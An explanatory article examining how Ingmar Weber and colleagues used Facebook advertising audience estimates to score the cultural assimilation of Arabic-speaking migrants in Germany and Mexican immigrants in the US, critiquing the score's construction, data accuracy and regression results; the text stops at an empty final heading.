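# Ingmar Weber and colleagues on measuring migrants' cultural assimilation with Facebook interests

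## What did the researchers want to measure, and what does Facebook's advertising data contain?

In 2018 and 2019 the computer scientist Ingmar Weber and two teams of co-authors used Facebook's advertising data to estimate how closely migrants' interests match those of the people they live among. Dubois, Zagheni and colleagues (2018), in *Studying Migrant Assimilation Through Facebook Interests*, found that Arabic-speaking migrants in Germany had interests less similar to the German population's than European migrants did, and that young, educated men came closest. Stewart, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Rock, Rap, or Reggaeton*, studied the musical tastes of Mexican immigrants and Mexican Americans in the United States. They found that first-generation immigrants already shared much of the taste of both white and Black Americans. Later generations did too, except for those the team identified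 by their use of Spanish.

Antoine Dubois of Aalto University led the German study, and Ian Stewart of Georgia Tech led the American one during an internship at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research. Emilio Zagheni, a demographer who also worked at the institute, co-authored both. Weber, then at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and now at Saarland University, is the last author of the German study and the fourth of five on the American one. Neither paper lists each author's contribution. Weber and Zagheni had previously used the locations of Yahoo e-mail users to estimate migration flows between countries.

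Governments and international organizations already track how migrants fare, with indicators such as education, language acquisition, poverty and intermarriage. Taste is harder to measure because it has no unit as clear as, for example, whether a person holds a diploma. A researcher must first decide which tastes count as German or American, then put the same questions to migrants and locals. Ideally, the researcher would also ask people who stayed in the country of origin, to learn whether a taste is typical of the new country or common to both. Stewart and colleagues add that some existing surveys of immigrants' musical taste cover only a few places, and that what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they listen to every day. Researchers also tend to use the first generation as the baseline for later ones, although the first generation may itself have changed since it arrived.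 Facebook has users in both Mexico and the United States, so researchers can run the same query in both countries.

### What "assimilation" means here

The American study draws on two sociological accounts of assimilation. The older one, straight-line assimilation, comes from sociologists in Chicago in the early twentieth century. They argued that the longer immigrants live in a society, the more they come to resemble the people born there. European immigrants to the United States roughly fit this account, because by the third generation most groups were hard to distinguish culturally from the white majority.

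Sociologists later developed the theory of segmented assimilation for immigrants who came from Latin America and Asia after 1965. It holds that better-off immigrants still assimilate as the straight-line account describes, while poorer ones settle in poor neighborhoods, where their children grow up alongside disadvantaged native minorities, such as African Americans, and often take on their norms and styles. If so, the children of poor immigrants should move closer to a native minority, rather than to the white majority as the straight-line account predicts for each generation. Stewart and colleagues therefore measured the distance to white and to Black Americans separately.

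The psychologist John Berry proposed a different scheme with four outcomes, depending on whether a migrant keeps up their culture of origin and whether they take part in the wider society.

| | Takes part in the wider society | Stays apart from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the culture of origin** | Integration | Separation |
| **Gives it up** | Assimilation | Marginalization |

Both Facebook studies score migrants on topics that are more popular in the destination country than in the country of origin, so the scores mainly reflect participation. Neither study reports a separate score for how far migrants keep their original culture, which makes it hard to tell a group that Berry would call integrated from one he would call assimilated.

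*Using Facebook and LinkedIn Data to Study International Mobility*, a later chapter by several of the same researchers, uses the word assimilation "in a technical or neutral sense" for a measure of the distance between groups. A group is more assimilated when that distance is smaller.

In everyday speech, "assimilation" also describes a process in which people change after they arrive, and often a demand that they should. A single measurement of the distance between migrants' and locals' interests can't show whether migrants have changed. Migrants from a neighboring country may have shared most local tastes before they moved, so they would score high without having changed. The distance can also shrink because the locals have changed. Facebook doesn't report how long people have lived in a country, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge is a key variable for studying assimilation. They also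 depart from the neutral sense of the word when they open their paper by calling migrant assimilation a major challenge for European societies.

### How Facebook counts an audience

Facebook sells advertisements targeted at chosen kinds of people. An advertiser picks criteria such as place, age, gender, language and interests, and Facebook gives an audience estimate of how many monthly users match. Facebook shows this estimate before the advertiser buys anything, so researchers can collect it without placing an ad.

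Dubois and colleagues, for example, asked Facebook how many users between 18 and 65 speak Arabic, live in Germany and have an interest in football. On May 3, 2018, the answer was 530,000. Replacing football with another topic gives a second count for the same group, and repeating a request for a different group allows the two groups to be compared. The team automated these requests with an open-source Python program that queries Facebook's Marketing API, the interface through which software can manage ads. The result is a large grid of counts by group and topic, with no names or individual records.

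The counts are approximate. As of November 2020, according to *Using Facebook and LinkedIn Data to Study International Mobility*, Facebook rounded figures in the thousands to the nearest hundred, figures in the tens of thousands to the nearest thousand, and so on, which leaves two significant digits. If the same rule held in 2018, the true count behind the 530,000 lay between 525,000 and 535,000, an error of about one percent at most. The error is largest, approaching five percent, for counts just above a power of ten such as 1,000 or 10,000.

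Small audiences are a bigger problem. Ali (2018), in *Measuring Bias in Facebook's Ad-Targeting Attributes*, a master's thesis on the same data, found that Facebook reported any audience smaller than 1,000 as 1,000. A topic with 40 followers in a small migrant group would therefore look 25 times as popular as it was. Both assimilation studies guarded against this by choosing topics with large worldwide audiences, although such a topic can still have few followers in one group.

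Anyone repeating the work today would get coarser data. Facebook (2021) announced that from October 5 of that year it would begin replacing single figures with ranges, including for interest categories. The April 2026 version of *Ad Account Reachestimate*, documentation for programmers from Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes a reply with a lower and an upper bound. According to The Keyword's *Meta to remove detailed targeting options in Ads Manager*, Meta has also been merging its detailed targeting options. Some of the original topics may therefore no longer exist as separate choices.

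### Who counts as a migrant

Facebook has no category called "migrant," so both studies use its "expats" category to stand for migrants. In 2018, Facebook's documentation defined expats in one line as people whose original country of residence differs from their current one. Facebook later reworded the label to describe people who "used to live in" or "lived in" a given country.

How Facebook decides who is an expat is only partly known. In *Leveraging Facebook's Advertising Platform to Monitor Stocks of Migrants*, Zagheni, Weber and Gummadi (2017) inferred from a paper by Facebook researchers that the company probably uses the hometown and current city that users enter in their profiles, along with patterns in their friendships, such as having at least two friends in the old country and two in the new. The label is partly a guess. It also groups refugees, students and executives on a foreign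 posting together, and it may not match being born abroad, which most official statistics record. At the time, Facebook offered 52 separate countries or territories of origin and a general category for all expats. Most Arab countries were not on the list, so the German study had to use Arabic speakers within the general category.

Zagheni and colleagues tested whether the label was good enough to count migrants, and their results are the main reason to trust it. Facebook reported 202 million adult expats worldwide in May 2017, while the United Nations estimated 244 million foreign-born people in 2015. Within the United States, they compared each origin group's share of a state's Facebook users with its share of the population in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. A linear fit explained about 94 percent of the variation. The fit with World Bank figures across 96 countries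 was weaker, explaining about 60 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

Facebook tended to count too many young migrants and too few older ones, and the size of the error depended on the country of origin. When the team built these patterns into a model and predicted migrant numbers in states not used to fit it, the average error fell from 56 percent to 37 percent, which is still large for any one group in any one state. The label is better at showing where a group is relatively large than at giving its exact size. *Using Facebook and LinkedIn Data to Study International Mobility* also warns that every year Facebook changed its definition of having lived in a country, so a difference between two dates may come from the definition rather than a real change in the migrant population.

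### What an interest is

An interest is one of hundreds of thousands of topic labels, such as "Berlin," "Brewery" or "hip hop," that Facebook attaches to users. On its advertising page, as Ali quotes it, Facebook describes people with a given label as those who "have expressed an interest in" the topic or who "like pages related to" it.

The two studies disagree about where these labels come from. Dubois and colleagues call them "algorithmically generated" from likes, page visits and other signals. Stewart and colleagues call them self-reported, and consider it an advantage over surveys that immigrants report the styles they prefer spontaneously. They add that, because users select the labels, an interest may be closer to a performance of identity than to a true preference.

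The evidence favors the German paper. Zagheni and colleagues, including Weber, had already described interests as something Facebook infers from what people do on Facebook and affiliated websites. AdExchanger's *Mamma Mia Facebook Is Killing Thousands Of Unused Ad Targeting Options* gives an example close to the American study: if someone likes a band's post, Facebook might infer that the person is into that genre of music. Anupam Das, a computer scientist who studied the accuracy of the labels, said in an NC State release that many users do not even know they can look up the interests Facebook has listed for them, so those users can hardly have reported the lists themselves. Liking a page is deliberate, so the inputs include some self-report, but Facebook infers the label from the page.

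The main worry with self-declared interests would be sincerity, since a teenager might claim to love a band to impress friends, whereas the worry with interests inferred by software is that it makes different mistakes for different groups. Dubois and colleagues raise the possibility that Facebook processes Arabic text less well than German text, or just differently, which would make the gap between the two groups' interests partly an artifact. Inference may also confuse circumstances with taste. Someone who has just moved to Berlin will look at pages about Berlin to find a flat or a doctor, and Facebook could well list the city as one of their interests as a result.

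### How accurate the labels are

The largest check of Facebook's labels covers only three simple ones: sex, age and region. *Is Facebook's advertising data accurate enough for use in social science research* (2022), by Grow, Perrotta and colleagues, again including Weber and Zagheni, used a survey about COVID-19 for which the team had recruited people through Facebook ads in seven European countries and the United States. Each ad went to one narrow group of users, such as men aged 25 to 44 in the western United States, so the ad a person clicked on showed how Facebook had classified them. The team compared this with the person's own answers. Among 137,224 respondents, Facebook was right about all three labels for 86 percent (in Belgium and France) to 93 percent (in the Netherlands), depending on the country.

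Those figures are reassuring about the age and gender breakdowns in the assimilation studies, but they are little help in judging the rest of the data. Users tell Facebook their age and gender when they sign up, so a match mostly shows that people give the same answer twice. Facebook partly infers users' region, and it was less accurate for some regions. Only about two-thirds of the respondents it placed in London said they lived there. Grow and colleagues did not test interests or expat status, but they suggested testing expat status by advertising a short survey to Turkish immigrants in Germany and asking respondents where they were born.

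Grow and colleagues cite earlier checks showing that accuracy varies greatly between labels. In a survey advertised to Polish migrants in four European countries, 96 percent of the people who arrived through the ads were Polish migrants, though other people presumably had little reason to click. In Kenya, Facebook's label for education matched the respondent's answer only about 13 percent of the time, and in the United States, only about 23 percent of the people Facebook classified as Black described themselves that way.

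The most direct evidence on how accurate the interests are comes from asking users to rate their own. For *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players*, Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2024) recruited 154 people who installed a browser extension that collected the interests Facebook, Google, Twitter and LinkedIn had assigned to them. The extension showed these interests in random order, without naming the platform, and participants rated each from one star (irrelevant) to five (very relevant). They gave four or five stars to 38.6 percent of the Facebook interests and one or two stars to 44.4 percent. The typical participant had 317 Facebook interests, so well over a hundred of them would have been largely irrelevant.

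The sample was small, mostly male and under 36, and the study did not single out migrants. Interests with larger audiences scored better, which helps the assimilation studies because both teams had picked topics with large audiences. The better scores may be partly due to chance, since a popular topic is more likely to suit any given person.

Wrong labels can bias a comparison between groups. In an invented example, 40 percent of locals and 10 percent of migrants care about a topic, so migrants are a quarter as interested as locals. If Facebook wrongly assigns the topic to another 20 percent of each group, the shares become 60 and 30 percent, and migrants look half as interested. Errors that affect both groups equally therefore make them look more alike than they are, while uneven errors, which would occur if Facebook handled Arabic poorly, could bias the result in either direction.

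Ali's thesis offers a hint that Facebook's data does even out differences between groups. Ali compared Facebook's job-related interests with a survey of 300 Americans about the kinds of work they would like to do, and found smaller gaps on Facebook than in the survey, both between men and women and between white and Black respondents. This is limited evidence, because the survey was small and wanting a job in engineering is different from having "engineering" on a list of interests. But if Facebook's data also evens out differences in musical and cultural interests, it would make migrants look more similar to locals than they are.

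## How was the score built, and what did it show about Arabic-speaking migrants in Germany?

In the summer of 2017, Dubois and colleagues listed 3,000 interests with very large audiences on Facebook worldwide, because querying every available interest would have taken too long. Facebook later removed 93 of them, leaving 2,907.

For each interest, the team collected audience estimates for three groups. The destination group was people in Germany whom Facebook did not label as expats. The migrant group was Arabic-speaking expats in Germany, and the home group was non-expats in the 22 countries of the Arab League. The team also scored Austrian, French, Spanish and Turkish migrants in Germany, using each group's country of origin as its home group.

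### From audience counts to a score

The groups differ greatly in size, so their raw audiences are not comparable. Percentages would solve that problem but leave another. Heavy users collect more interests, so a group of them would look keener on almost everything. To correct for this, the team divided each audience by the sum of the group's audiences for all the interests:

IR(i) = A(i) / [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(n)]

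Here A(i) is the group's audience for interest i, n is the number of interests, and IR(i) is the interest ratio. If a group became twice as active and all its audiences doubled, the numerator and denominator would both double and the ratio would stay the same. The correction fails if the extra activity is concentrated on certain topics. For example, migrants who spend their extra time on Facebook following news from home will have higher ratios for topics in that news and lower ratios for everything else.

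The next step was to choose topics that could show a difference. "Technology" and "Music" are popular in many countries, so sharing them with Germans is no sign of assimilation. The team kept only the interests with a higher ratio in Germany than in the home group, which they call "distinctly German." They then ranked these by how many times higher the German ratio was and kept the top half. Each remaining interest received an assimilation score:

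AS(i) = IR(i) among migrants / IR(i) in the destination group

A score of 1 means that the migrants' ratio equals the Germans', and an interest that scores 1 or more counts as fully assimilated. The group's overall score is the median across the selected interests, so a few extreme values have little effect on it. An overall score of 0.64 means that for the interest with the middle score, the migrants' ratio was 64 percent of the Germans'. It doesn't mean that migrants share 64 percent of Germans' interests, or that 64 percent of migrants have assimilated.

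The paper illustrates the method with real audiences for five interests, shown in the table below. The interest ratios in brackets are recalculated from these audiences, so a few differ slightly from the paper's rounded figures.

| Interest | Destination: Germany | Home: Arab League | Arabic-speaking migrants | Destination ratio ÷ home ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 6,200,000 (0.632) | 1,500,000 (0.036) | 320,000 (0.244) | 17 |
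| Brewery | 790,000 (0.081) | 260,000 (0.006) | 14,000 (0.011) | 13 |
| Music | 1,600,000 (0.163) | 6,400,000 (0.155) | 690,000 (0.525) | 1.05 |
| Technology | 1,200,000 (0.122) | 12,000,000 (0.292) | 120,000 (0.091) | 0.42 |
| God in Islam | 14,000 (0.001) | 21,000,000 (0.510) | 170,000 (0.129) | 0.003 |
| Total | 9,804,000 | 41,160,000 | 1,314,000 | |

Berlin, Brewery and, narrowly, Music have higher ratios in Germany than in the Arab League. Keeping the top half leaves Berlin and Brewery. Berlin scores 0.244 / 0.632, or 0.39, and Brewery scores 0.14 in the paper (0.13 without the intermediate rounding). The migrants' overall score on this list would be the median of the two, which is their midpoint, about 0.26.

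### Why keeping a home culture lowers the score

The interest ratios in each group add up to 1, so a higher ratio for one topic means lower ratios for others. If "God in Islam" had not been on the list, the migrants' total would fall from 1,314,000 to 1,144,000, while the German total would hardly change. The migrants' score for Berlin would rise from about 0.39 to 0.44, even though the number of migrants interested in Berlin would still be 320,000. If instead twice as many migrants had "God in Islam" among their interests, the score for Berlin would drop to 0.34.

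Migrants who keep up interests from home therefore score lower on German topics than migrants who drop them, even if both follow the same German topics. In Berry's terms, a group that integrates would score below an equally engaged group that gives up its culture of origin. The paper doesn't discuss this effect. Any topic that migrants like more than locals do has the same result, not only topics related to religion or Arab culture. Deleting "Music," which makes up more than half of the migrants' total, would raise their score for Berlin to 0.68.

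The list has 2,907 interests, so no single topic has much influence on the score. But the many topics connected with Arab countries and Islam could still affect it together, and the published scores do not show how much of the gap comes from them.

### The results

European migrants scored higher than Arabic-speaking migrants, as the following table shows.

| Group in Germany | Overall score |
|---|---|
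| Turkish-speaking non-expats | 0.922 |
| Austrian migrants | 0.900 |
| Spanish migrants | 0.864 |
| French migrants | 0.803 |
| All Turkish speakers | 0.746 |
| Arabic-speaking migrants | 0.643 |

Turkish speakers whom Facebook did not label as expats scored highest. Many of them are probably descendants of the "guest workers" whom West Germany recruited from Turkey and other countries between 1955 and 1973, so comparing them with Turkish speakers as a whole is the closest the study comes to comparing generations. Their score partly compares them with themselves, because the destination group includes every non-expat in Germany, but they are a small part of that group.

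Within the Arabic-speaking group, the team compared men with women, and people of different ages and levels of education.

| Arabic-speaking migrants | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.648 |
| Women | 0.503 |
| Under 18 | 0.590 |
| 18–24 | 0.665 |
| 25–44 | 0.603 |
| 45–64 | 0.504 |
| Over 64 | 0.553 |
| University graduates | 0.637 |
| Non-graduates | 0.626 |
| Male graduates, 18–24 | 0.677 |
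| Male graduates, 25–44 | 0.620 |
| Female non-graduates, 45–64 | 0.461 |

The gap between men and women is one of the largest in the table, but it may reflect the choice of interests as much as any difference in assimilation. The paper describes only one comparison group, all non-expats in Germany, with no separate comparison with German women. If the selected interests appeal more to men, German women would also score below 1, and Arabic-speaking women could match them exactly and still score lower than Arabic-speaking men. Similarly, young migrants may score well because the list includes many topics that young people everywhere like.

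The whole group's score of 0.643 is close to the men's, which makes sense if most of the users were men. Destatis, Germany's federal statistical office, reported in *Ausländische Bevölkerung* (2018) that men made up 61 percent of the Syrians and 59 percent of the Iraqis in Germany at the end of 2017.

Education appears to matter much less. Graduates and non-graduates both score below the group as a whole, which Dubois and colleagues attribute to the way they combined the scores. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data. In an invented example with three interests, graduates score 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and non-graduates score 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so both groups have a median of 0.6. If the two groups count equally, their combined scores are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.75, with a median of 0.7. The median rises because the groups have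 their lowest scores on different interests, and each low score is averaged with a higher one from the other group. Facebook may also lack education data for some users, who would then count toward the whole group but neither subgroup.

Scores for the smallest subgroups call for the most caution. Only 14,000 Arabic-speaking migrants had "Brewery" among their interests. Once the team split them by sex, age and education, some audiences could easily have fallen below 1,000, the smallest number Facebook reports. Those audiences would have been overcounted, which could push a subgroup's score in either direction.

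### What the checks tested

The team first checked whether Arabic-speaking expats were a good substitute for migrants from Arab countries. For each of Germany's 16 states, they compared the number of these users per square kilometer with the refugee figures that Katz, Noring and Garrelts (2016) compiled for the Brookings Institution in *Cities and Refugees*. The correlation was 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

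The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because densities vary enormously between German states. Katz and colleagues found that Berlin hosted 64.5 times as many refugees per square kilometer as rural Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Three city-states, Berlin, Hamburg and Bremen, have far higher densities than the rest and largely determine the correlation. Germany also assigns refugees to states by a quota based one-third on population and two-thirds on tax revenue, so crowded states receive more of them per square kilometer. Almost any group spread roughly like the general population would pass this test. Comparing refugees per resident would have been more demanding, but even a perfect match would only show that Facebook had located the migrants correctly, and would not test its data on their interests.

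For the second check, which concerned the score itself, Dubois and colleagues recalculated it with random subsets of between 100 and 2,900 interests. The score stabilized once a subset had at least 500 interests. With subsets that large, scores differed from their mean by 4.7 percent on average and by 10.4 percent at most. The team also tried keeping the top 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of distinctly German interests instead of the top half, and found the same trends.

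By this standard, the gap between men and women is too large to result from which topics the team happened to draw. The gap between graduates and non-graduates, at less than 2 percent, is smaller than the average drift. It might still be real if both groups' scores drift together, but the paper doesn't report how stable the gap itself was. This check also couldn't reveal a bias in the original list, because all the subsets came from that list, and the largest left out only seven topics.

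### What counts as German

The top eleven topics in the "German" ranking include Berlin and Brewery, but also British rock, psychedelic pop, space age pop, Warner Bros. and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Dubois and colleagues explain that Oktoberfest is missing because the list started from topics with large audiences worldwide. The Bundesliga, Germany's soccer league and their example of a typically German interest, isn't among the eleven either.

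"Distinctly German" therefore means only that a topic is relatively more popular in Germany than in the Arab League. That is also true of much English-language pop culture, so a list made for Sweden or Canada might look much the same. Someone who already listened to British rock in Aleppo would score high on the day they arrived. A migrant who has learned German and joined the local carnival club might not score any higher for it, because topics that specific are unlikely to have a large enough worldwide audience to be included.

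One entry near the top, "Die (musician)," is the guitarist of a Japanese metal band. His name is spelled like a German word for "the." It seems more likely that Facebook's software confused the two than that Germans are unusually interested in him. If so, this topic measures how much German text people come across on Facebook, and people who use Facebook mostly in Arabic will score low on it whatever their tastes.

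This supports the team's concern that Facebook may process Arabic and German content differently. The interest ratio partly protects against such errors. If Facebook missed a third of all interests expressed in Arabic, evenly across topics, every audience would shrink by the same proportion and the ratios would not change. But an error that affects only some topics, as with "Die," would still distort the ratios.

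The choice of home group also shapes the list. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that pooling 22 Arab countries may introduce bias. They write that it "would highly influence our results," but they seem to have meant that it would not, because they reason that about 75 percent of Arab migrants in Germany come from Syria and Iraq. Destatis counted 698,950 Syrians and 237,365 Iraqis in Germany at the end of 2017, far more than the 75,620 Moroccans. The migrant group is therefore fairly uniform in origin, unlike the home group. A topic that is popular in both Germany and Syria but unpopular in Egypt and Morocco could count as distinctly German, which would raise Syrians' assimilation scores for an interest they already had before migrating.

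### Similar now, or changed since arrival?

Without arrival dates, the Austrian score of 0.900 is hard to interpret. It could reflect decades of living in Germany, or a similarity that existed before they moved, since most Austrians grow up speaking German.

The groups had also lived in Germany for very different lengths of time. At the end of 2017, according to Destatis, the average stay was 28.4 years for Austrian citizens, 19.3 for Spaniards and 18.1 for the French. Many Syrians had arrived only since 2015, and even in a 2025 Destatis table their average stay was 6.1 years. The three European groups rank in the same order by score as by average stay, and Arabic speakers rank below them on both, as one would expect if migrants assimilate over time.

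Turkish speakers don't fit the pattern, scoring only 0.746 even though Turkish citizens had the longest average stay of these groups, 29.4 years. These comparisons are rough because the official figures cover foreign citizens, including people born in Germany, whose stay counts from birth. There are also too few groups to separate the effect of time from that of earlier similarity.

Scores for people still living in the home countries would have made the migrants' scores easier to interpret. Every topic on a group's list is, by design, less popular in the home country than in Germany, so people who never left would score below 1, but how far below depends on the country. If people in Austria scored 0.9 on the Austrian list, the Austrian migrants' 0.900 would mean that they were no closer to Germans than people in Austria were. If people in the Arab League scored 0.1 on their list, the Arabic-speaking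 migrants' 0.643 would be a large difference. The higher scores of European migrants may therefore partly reflect how similar interests in their home countries already were to those of Germans. Dubois and colleagues had the data to calculate these baselines, since they had used the home audiences to choose the topics, but they did not include them in their ten-page conference paper.

In the five-interest example, people in the Arab League would score about 0.06 for Berlin and 0.08 for Brewery, compared with 0.39 and 0.13 for the migrants. The migrants are much closer to Germans in their interest in Berlin, but only slightly closer in their interest in breweries. The difference for Berlin could come partly from a change in taste, but practical needs could also explain it, and people who were already interested in Berlin may have been more likely to move to Germany.

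## What did musical taste show about Mexican immigrants in the United States?

The American study addressed a long-standing doubt among critics of immigration about whether Mexicans are willing or able to join the American mainstream. Vigdor (2011), in *Comparing Immigrant Assimilation in North America and Europe*, noted that many Americans feared Mexican and Central American immigrants were becoming a lasting underclass and a permanent linguistic minority. The evidence on how far Mexicans had assimilated was mixed.

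Stewart and colleagues chose music because sociologists regard taste as one way people show which group they belong to. Pierre Bourdieu argued that taste marks a person's status. A liking for opera, for example, suggests a privileged background. Other sociologists argue that differences in taste also help keep ethnic groups apart. If the gap in taste between Mexican Americans and other Americans narrows from one generation to the next, the boundary between them is probably weakening.

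Few researchers had studied the musical tastes of Mexican immigrants. The sociologists Edward Telles and Vilma Ortiz had found that Mexican Americans liked both US Latino music and genres they termed "American, black". Kyla Thomas compared people of Mexican origin with white and Black Americans, using a 2002 national survey of arts participation and a long-running study of Mexican Americans. According to the abstract in the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Sounds of disadvantage* (2021), Thomas found many differences in taste, which shrank after the first generation but did not disappear. Socioeconomic status explained most of these differences, and ethnic isolation and discrimination explained some. Among Black Americans, by contrast, racial disadvantage mattered far more than socioeconomic status.

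These surveys covered only people in the United States. Jiménez and Fitzgerald (2007) had argued that comparing migrants with Mexicans who stayed in Mexico is equally revealing, because migrants who become more like other Americans also become less like the people they left behind. Facebook made it possible to compare migrants with people still living in Mexico.

### Genres and groups

The team started from a published list of Facebook interests, added Latin American genres from Wikipedia and further genres suggested by Facebook's advertising platform, and kept the 741 genres with worldwide audiences above 100,000. They collected audience estimates for Mexican immigrants (9.4 million users), people in Mexico (62 million), non-Hispanic white Americans, or "Anglos" in the paper (112 million), and African Americans (29 million).

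They scored Mexican immigrants twice, once against Anglos and once against African Americans, using a separate list of genres each time. They calculated the score as in the German study, except that they ranked genres by the difference between the destination and home groups' interest ratios, rather than by how many times higher the destination ratio was.

Ranking genres by difference instead of quotient favors big genres. Suppose rock makes up 5 percent of Anglos' musical interests and 3 percent of those in Mexico, while a niche genre makes up 0.02 and 0.001 percent. The niche genre ranks higher by quotient because it is 20 times as popular among Anglos, but rock ranks higher by difference, with a gap of 2 percentage points against about 0.02. Using the difference makes oddities like the Japanese guitarist on the "German" list less likely, but it also means the score mostly reflects interest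 in genres with fans all over the world.

### Three stand-ins for the later generations

Facebook doesn't record whether someone's parents were immigrants. To find Mexican Americans born in the United States, the team took users whom Facebook labeled Hispanic but not expats, and narrowed them down in three ways:

| Stand-in | Facebook users |
|---|---|
| Interested in Mexico | 2,900,000 |
| Spanish-speaking | 1,700,000 |
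| Living in cities with many Mexican Americans | 4,100,000 |

Each of these stand-ins includes people outside the group it is meant to capture. A Spanish speaker in Miami may have Cuban parents, and a Hispanic resident of a heavily Mexican American city may have roots in El Salvador. None of the three separates immigrants' children from immigrants' grandchildren either. The stand-ins also overlap little, by 27 to 36 percent between any two and 11.7 percent across all three. Stewart and colleagues treat this as a reason to analyze them separately. A result for "the second generation" may therefore hold for one stand-in but not the others.

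The team checked the stand-ins against 2016 census microdata on Mexican Americans, comparing the mix of ages, education levels, genders, marital statuses and regions. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The stand-ins scored between 0.218 and 0.240, while randomly generated distributions averaged between 0.858 and 1.29. This is a weak test, because many groups of Hispanic Americans would probably also score better than random distributions. A group can also have the right mix of ages and regions without being of Mexican descent. The team asks readers to treat the analysis as "exploratory rather than definitive."

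### What the scores showed

First-generation immigrants had tastes close to those of both Anglos and African Americans. So did two of the three later-generation groups, those interested in Mexico and those living in Mexican American communities. The third group, Spanish speakers, had tastes further from both. The paper shows these results as smoothed curves without giving a median for each group, so it's hard to tell exactly how similar the tastes were.

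Stewart and colleagues suggest that speaking Spanish may be a sign of a "thick" ethnicity, one that shapes more of a person's life, but there are simpler explanations. People who use Facebook in Spanish come across fewer pages about English-language music. Also, as in the German study, keeping tastes from home lowers the score, so Spanish speakers who also like banda and cumbia will score lower on rock.

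People in Mexico were the furthest from Anglo taste, which was almost inevitable because the team had selected genres that were less popular in Mexico. They scored higher when compared with African Americans, which the team attributes to the growing popularity of rap and hip-hop in Mexico. This matters for the theory of segmented assimilation, in which the children of poor immigrants take on the styles of disadvantaged minorities in their neighborhoods. A Mexican American teenager's taste for rap could be evidence for that theory, but it could also have come from relatives in Mexico.

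MPIDR's announcement, *What musical taste reveals about cultural identity* (2019), reported that when the researchers looked at regions, immigrants' tastes were closer to those of African Americans than to those of Anglos. It suggested that immigrants may live nearer to African Americans or identify with the music of another disadvantaged group. Both explanations are possible, but neither is needed if the tastes of people in Mexico are also closer to those of African Americans.

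### Did immigrants change, or were they different to begin with?

Weber and colleagues offer two explanations for the first generation's high scores. Mexicans who move to the United States may be an unusual group who already liked American music, or they may have acquired the taste after arriving. As in the German study, a single measurement without arrival dates can't distinguish between the two. Comparing the immigrants with people in Mexico can't either, because the tastes of those who stayed may never have matched the tastes of those who left.

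Selective departure is another possibility, because average assimilation can rise when less assimilated immigrants leave, even if no one who stays changes. Vigdor found that average cultural assimilation in the United States rose during the recession of 2007–2009, and concluded that this was largely because fewer new immigrants arrived and less assimilated ones left.

Whatever the cause, the result supports Weber and colleagues' objection to using the first generation as a baseline. Researchers who find little difference between immigrants and their children may be missing a change that took place earlier.

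### Reading the regression

The team also asked which immigrants and Mexican Americans were closest to Anglo taste. In simple comparisons, English speakers scored higher than Spanish speakers and bilinguals, and people over 28 scored higher than teenagers. The teenagers' top genres included Southern hip-hop and gangsta rap, and they tended to lack an interest in alternative and progressive rock. But the paper describes the comparison group as US-born Anglos, not Anglo teenagers, and Anglo teenagers may well like hip-hop too.

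These characteristics are related (e.g. younger Hispanic users tend to speak more English). The team therefore ran a linear regression on the logarithm of the assimilation score to estimate the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. The last column below converts each coefficient into a multiple of the score, assuming natural logarithms.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Coefficient | Score multiplied by |
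|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Female | −0.272 | 0.76 |
| No high school diploma | Bachelor's degree or more | −0.381 | 0.68 |
| High school graduate | Bachelor's degree or more | −0.001 | 1.00 |
| Some college | Bachelor's degree or more | −0.190 | 0.83 |
| Aged 19–28 | 13–18 | 1.168 | 3.2 |
| Aged 29–38 | 13–18 | 0.996 | 2.7 |
| Aged 39–48 | 13–18 | 0.878 | 2.4 |
| Aged 49–65 | 13–18 | 0.730 | 2.1 |
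| English-speaking | Bilingual | 0.464 | 1.6 |
| Spanish-speaking | Bilingual | −1.045 | 0.35 |
| Later generation (interest in Mexico) | First generation | −0.922 | 0.40 |
| Later generation (communities) | First generation | −1.203 | 0.30 |
| Later generation (Spanish) | First generation | −1.547 | 0.21 |

According to the paper's text, "less educated" groups have higher scores, but in its table, people without a high school diploma score about a third lower than graduates of a four-year college. Stewart and colleagues list "higher educated" among the groups with higher scores in a conference poster, and MPIDR also reported that assimilation rises with education. The sentence in the paper is therefore probably a mistake, although the authors also report a negative effect of education in another model, which allows that effect to vary with age.

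The paper also reports that "younger" groups score higher, but this is true only among adults, whose scores fall steadily after age 28. Teenagers score lowest of all in both the simple comparisons and the regression, although the researchers summarize the comparisons as showing more assimilation among "older" people and the regression as showing more among "younger" ones.

The generation result is harder to explain. With other characteristics held constant, all three later-generation groups score far below the first generation, even the two that the paper elsewhere describes as highly assimilated. The researchers suggest that the later generations differ in age and other ways, which the regression takes into account. That could reconcile the two findings. If later generations speak more English, they could match immigrants overall while scoring lower than immigrants who speak the same language.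 But the researchers also report in the poster that the order of the generations reverses within states, with the later generation ahead, so the result is weak evidence about generations.

Each of the 20,145 observations in the regression table seems to be the score for one genre in one demographic combination, not one person's data, because the team had only audience counts. An example would be the score for rock among bilingual male immigrants aged 19 to 28 in the South with some college education. Two genders, four levels of education, five age groups, three language groups, four regions and four populations make at most 1,920 combinations. According to a footnote, the team used only the top 20 musical interests to limit the number of requests to Facebook, so there could be at most 38,400 observations.

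Scores for 20 genres in the same small group are not independent, so the very low p-values in the table overstate the certainty of the results. A combination with 2,000 people counts as much as one with 200,000, unless the team weighted the observations, which the paper doesn't mention. The characteristics together explain about 22 percent of the variation (R² = 0.217). Some of the rest must come from differences between genres, which the model as printed leaves out.

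Small audiences may also have lowered the later generations' scores. Dividing the 1.7 million Spanish speakers among 480 combinations of the other characteristics leaves an average of about 3,500 people in each, only some of whom like a given genre. If Facebook reported its minimum of 1,000 for all 20 genres in one combination, every genre would have an interest ratio of 5 percent, whatever the group's real tastes. Any genre with a ratio above 5 percent among Anglos would then score below 1, and the selection favors genres popular among Anglos. This would affect the three later-generation groups more because they are all much smaller than the immigrant group. The team may have dropped such counts, but the paper doesn't describe how it handled them.

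### The check against Vigdor's index

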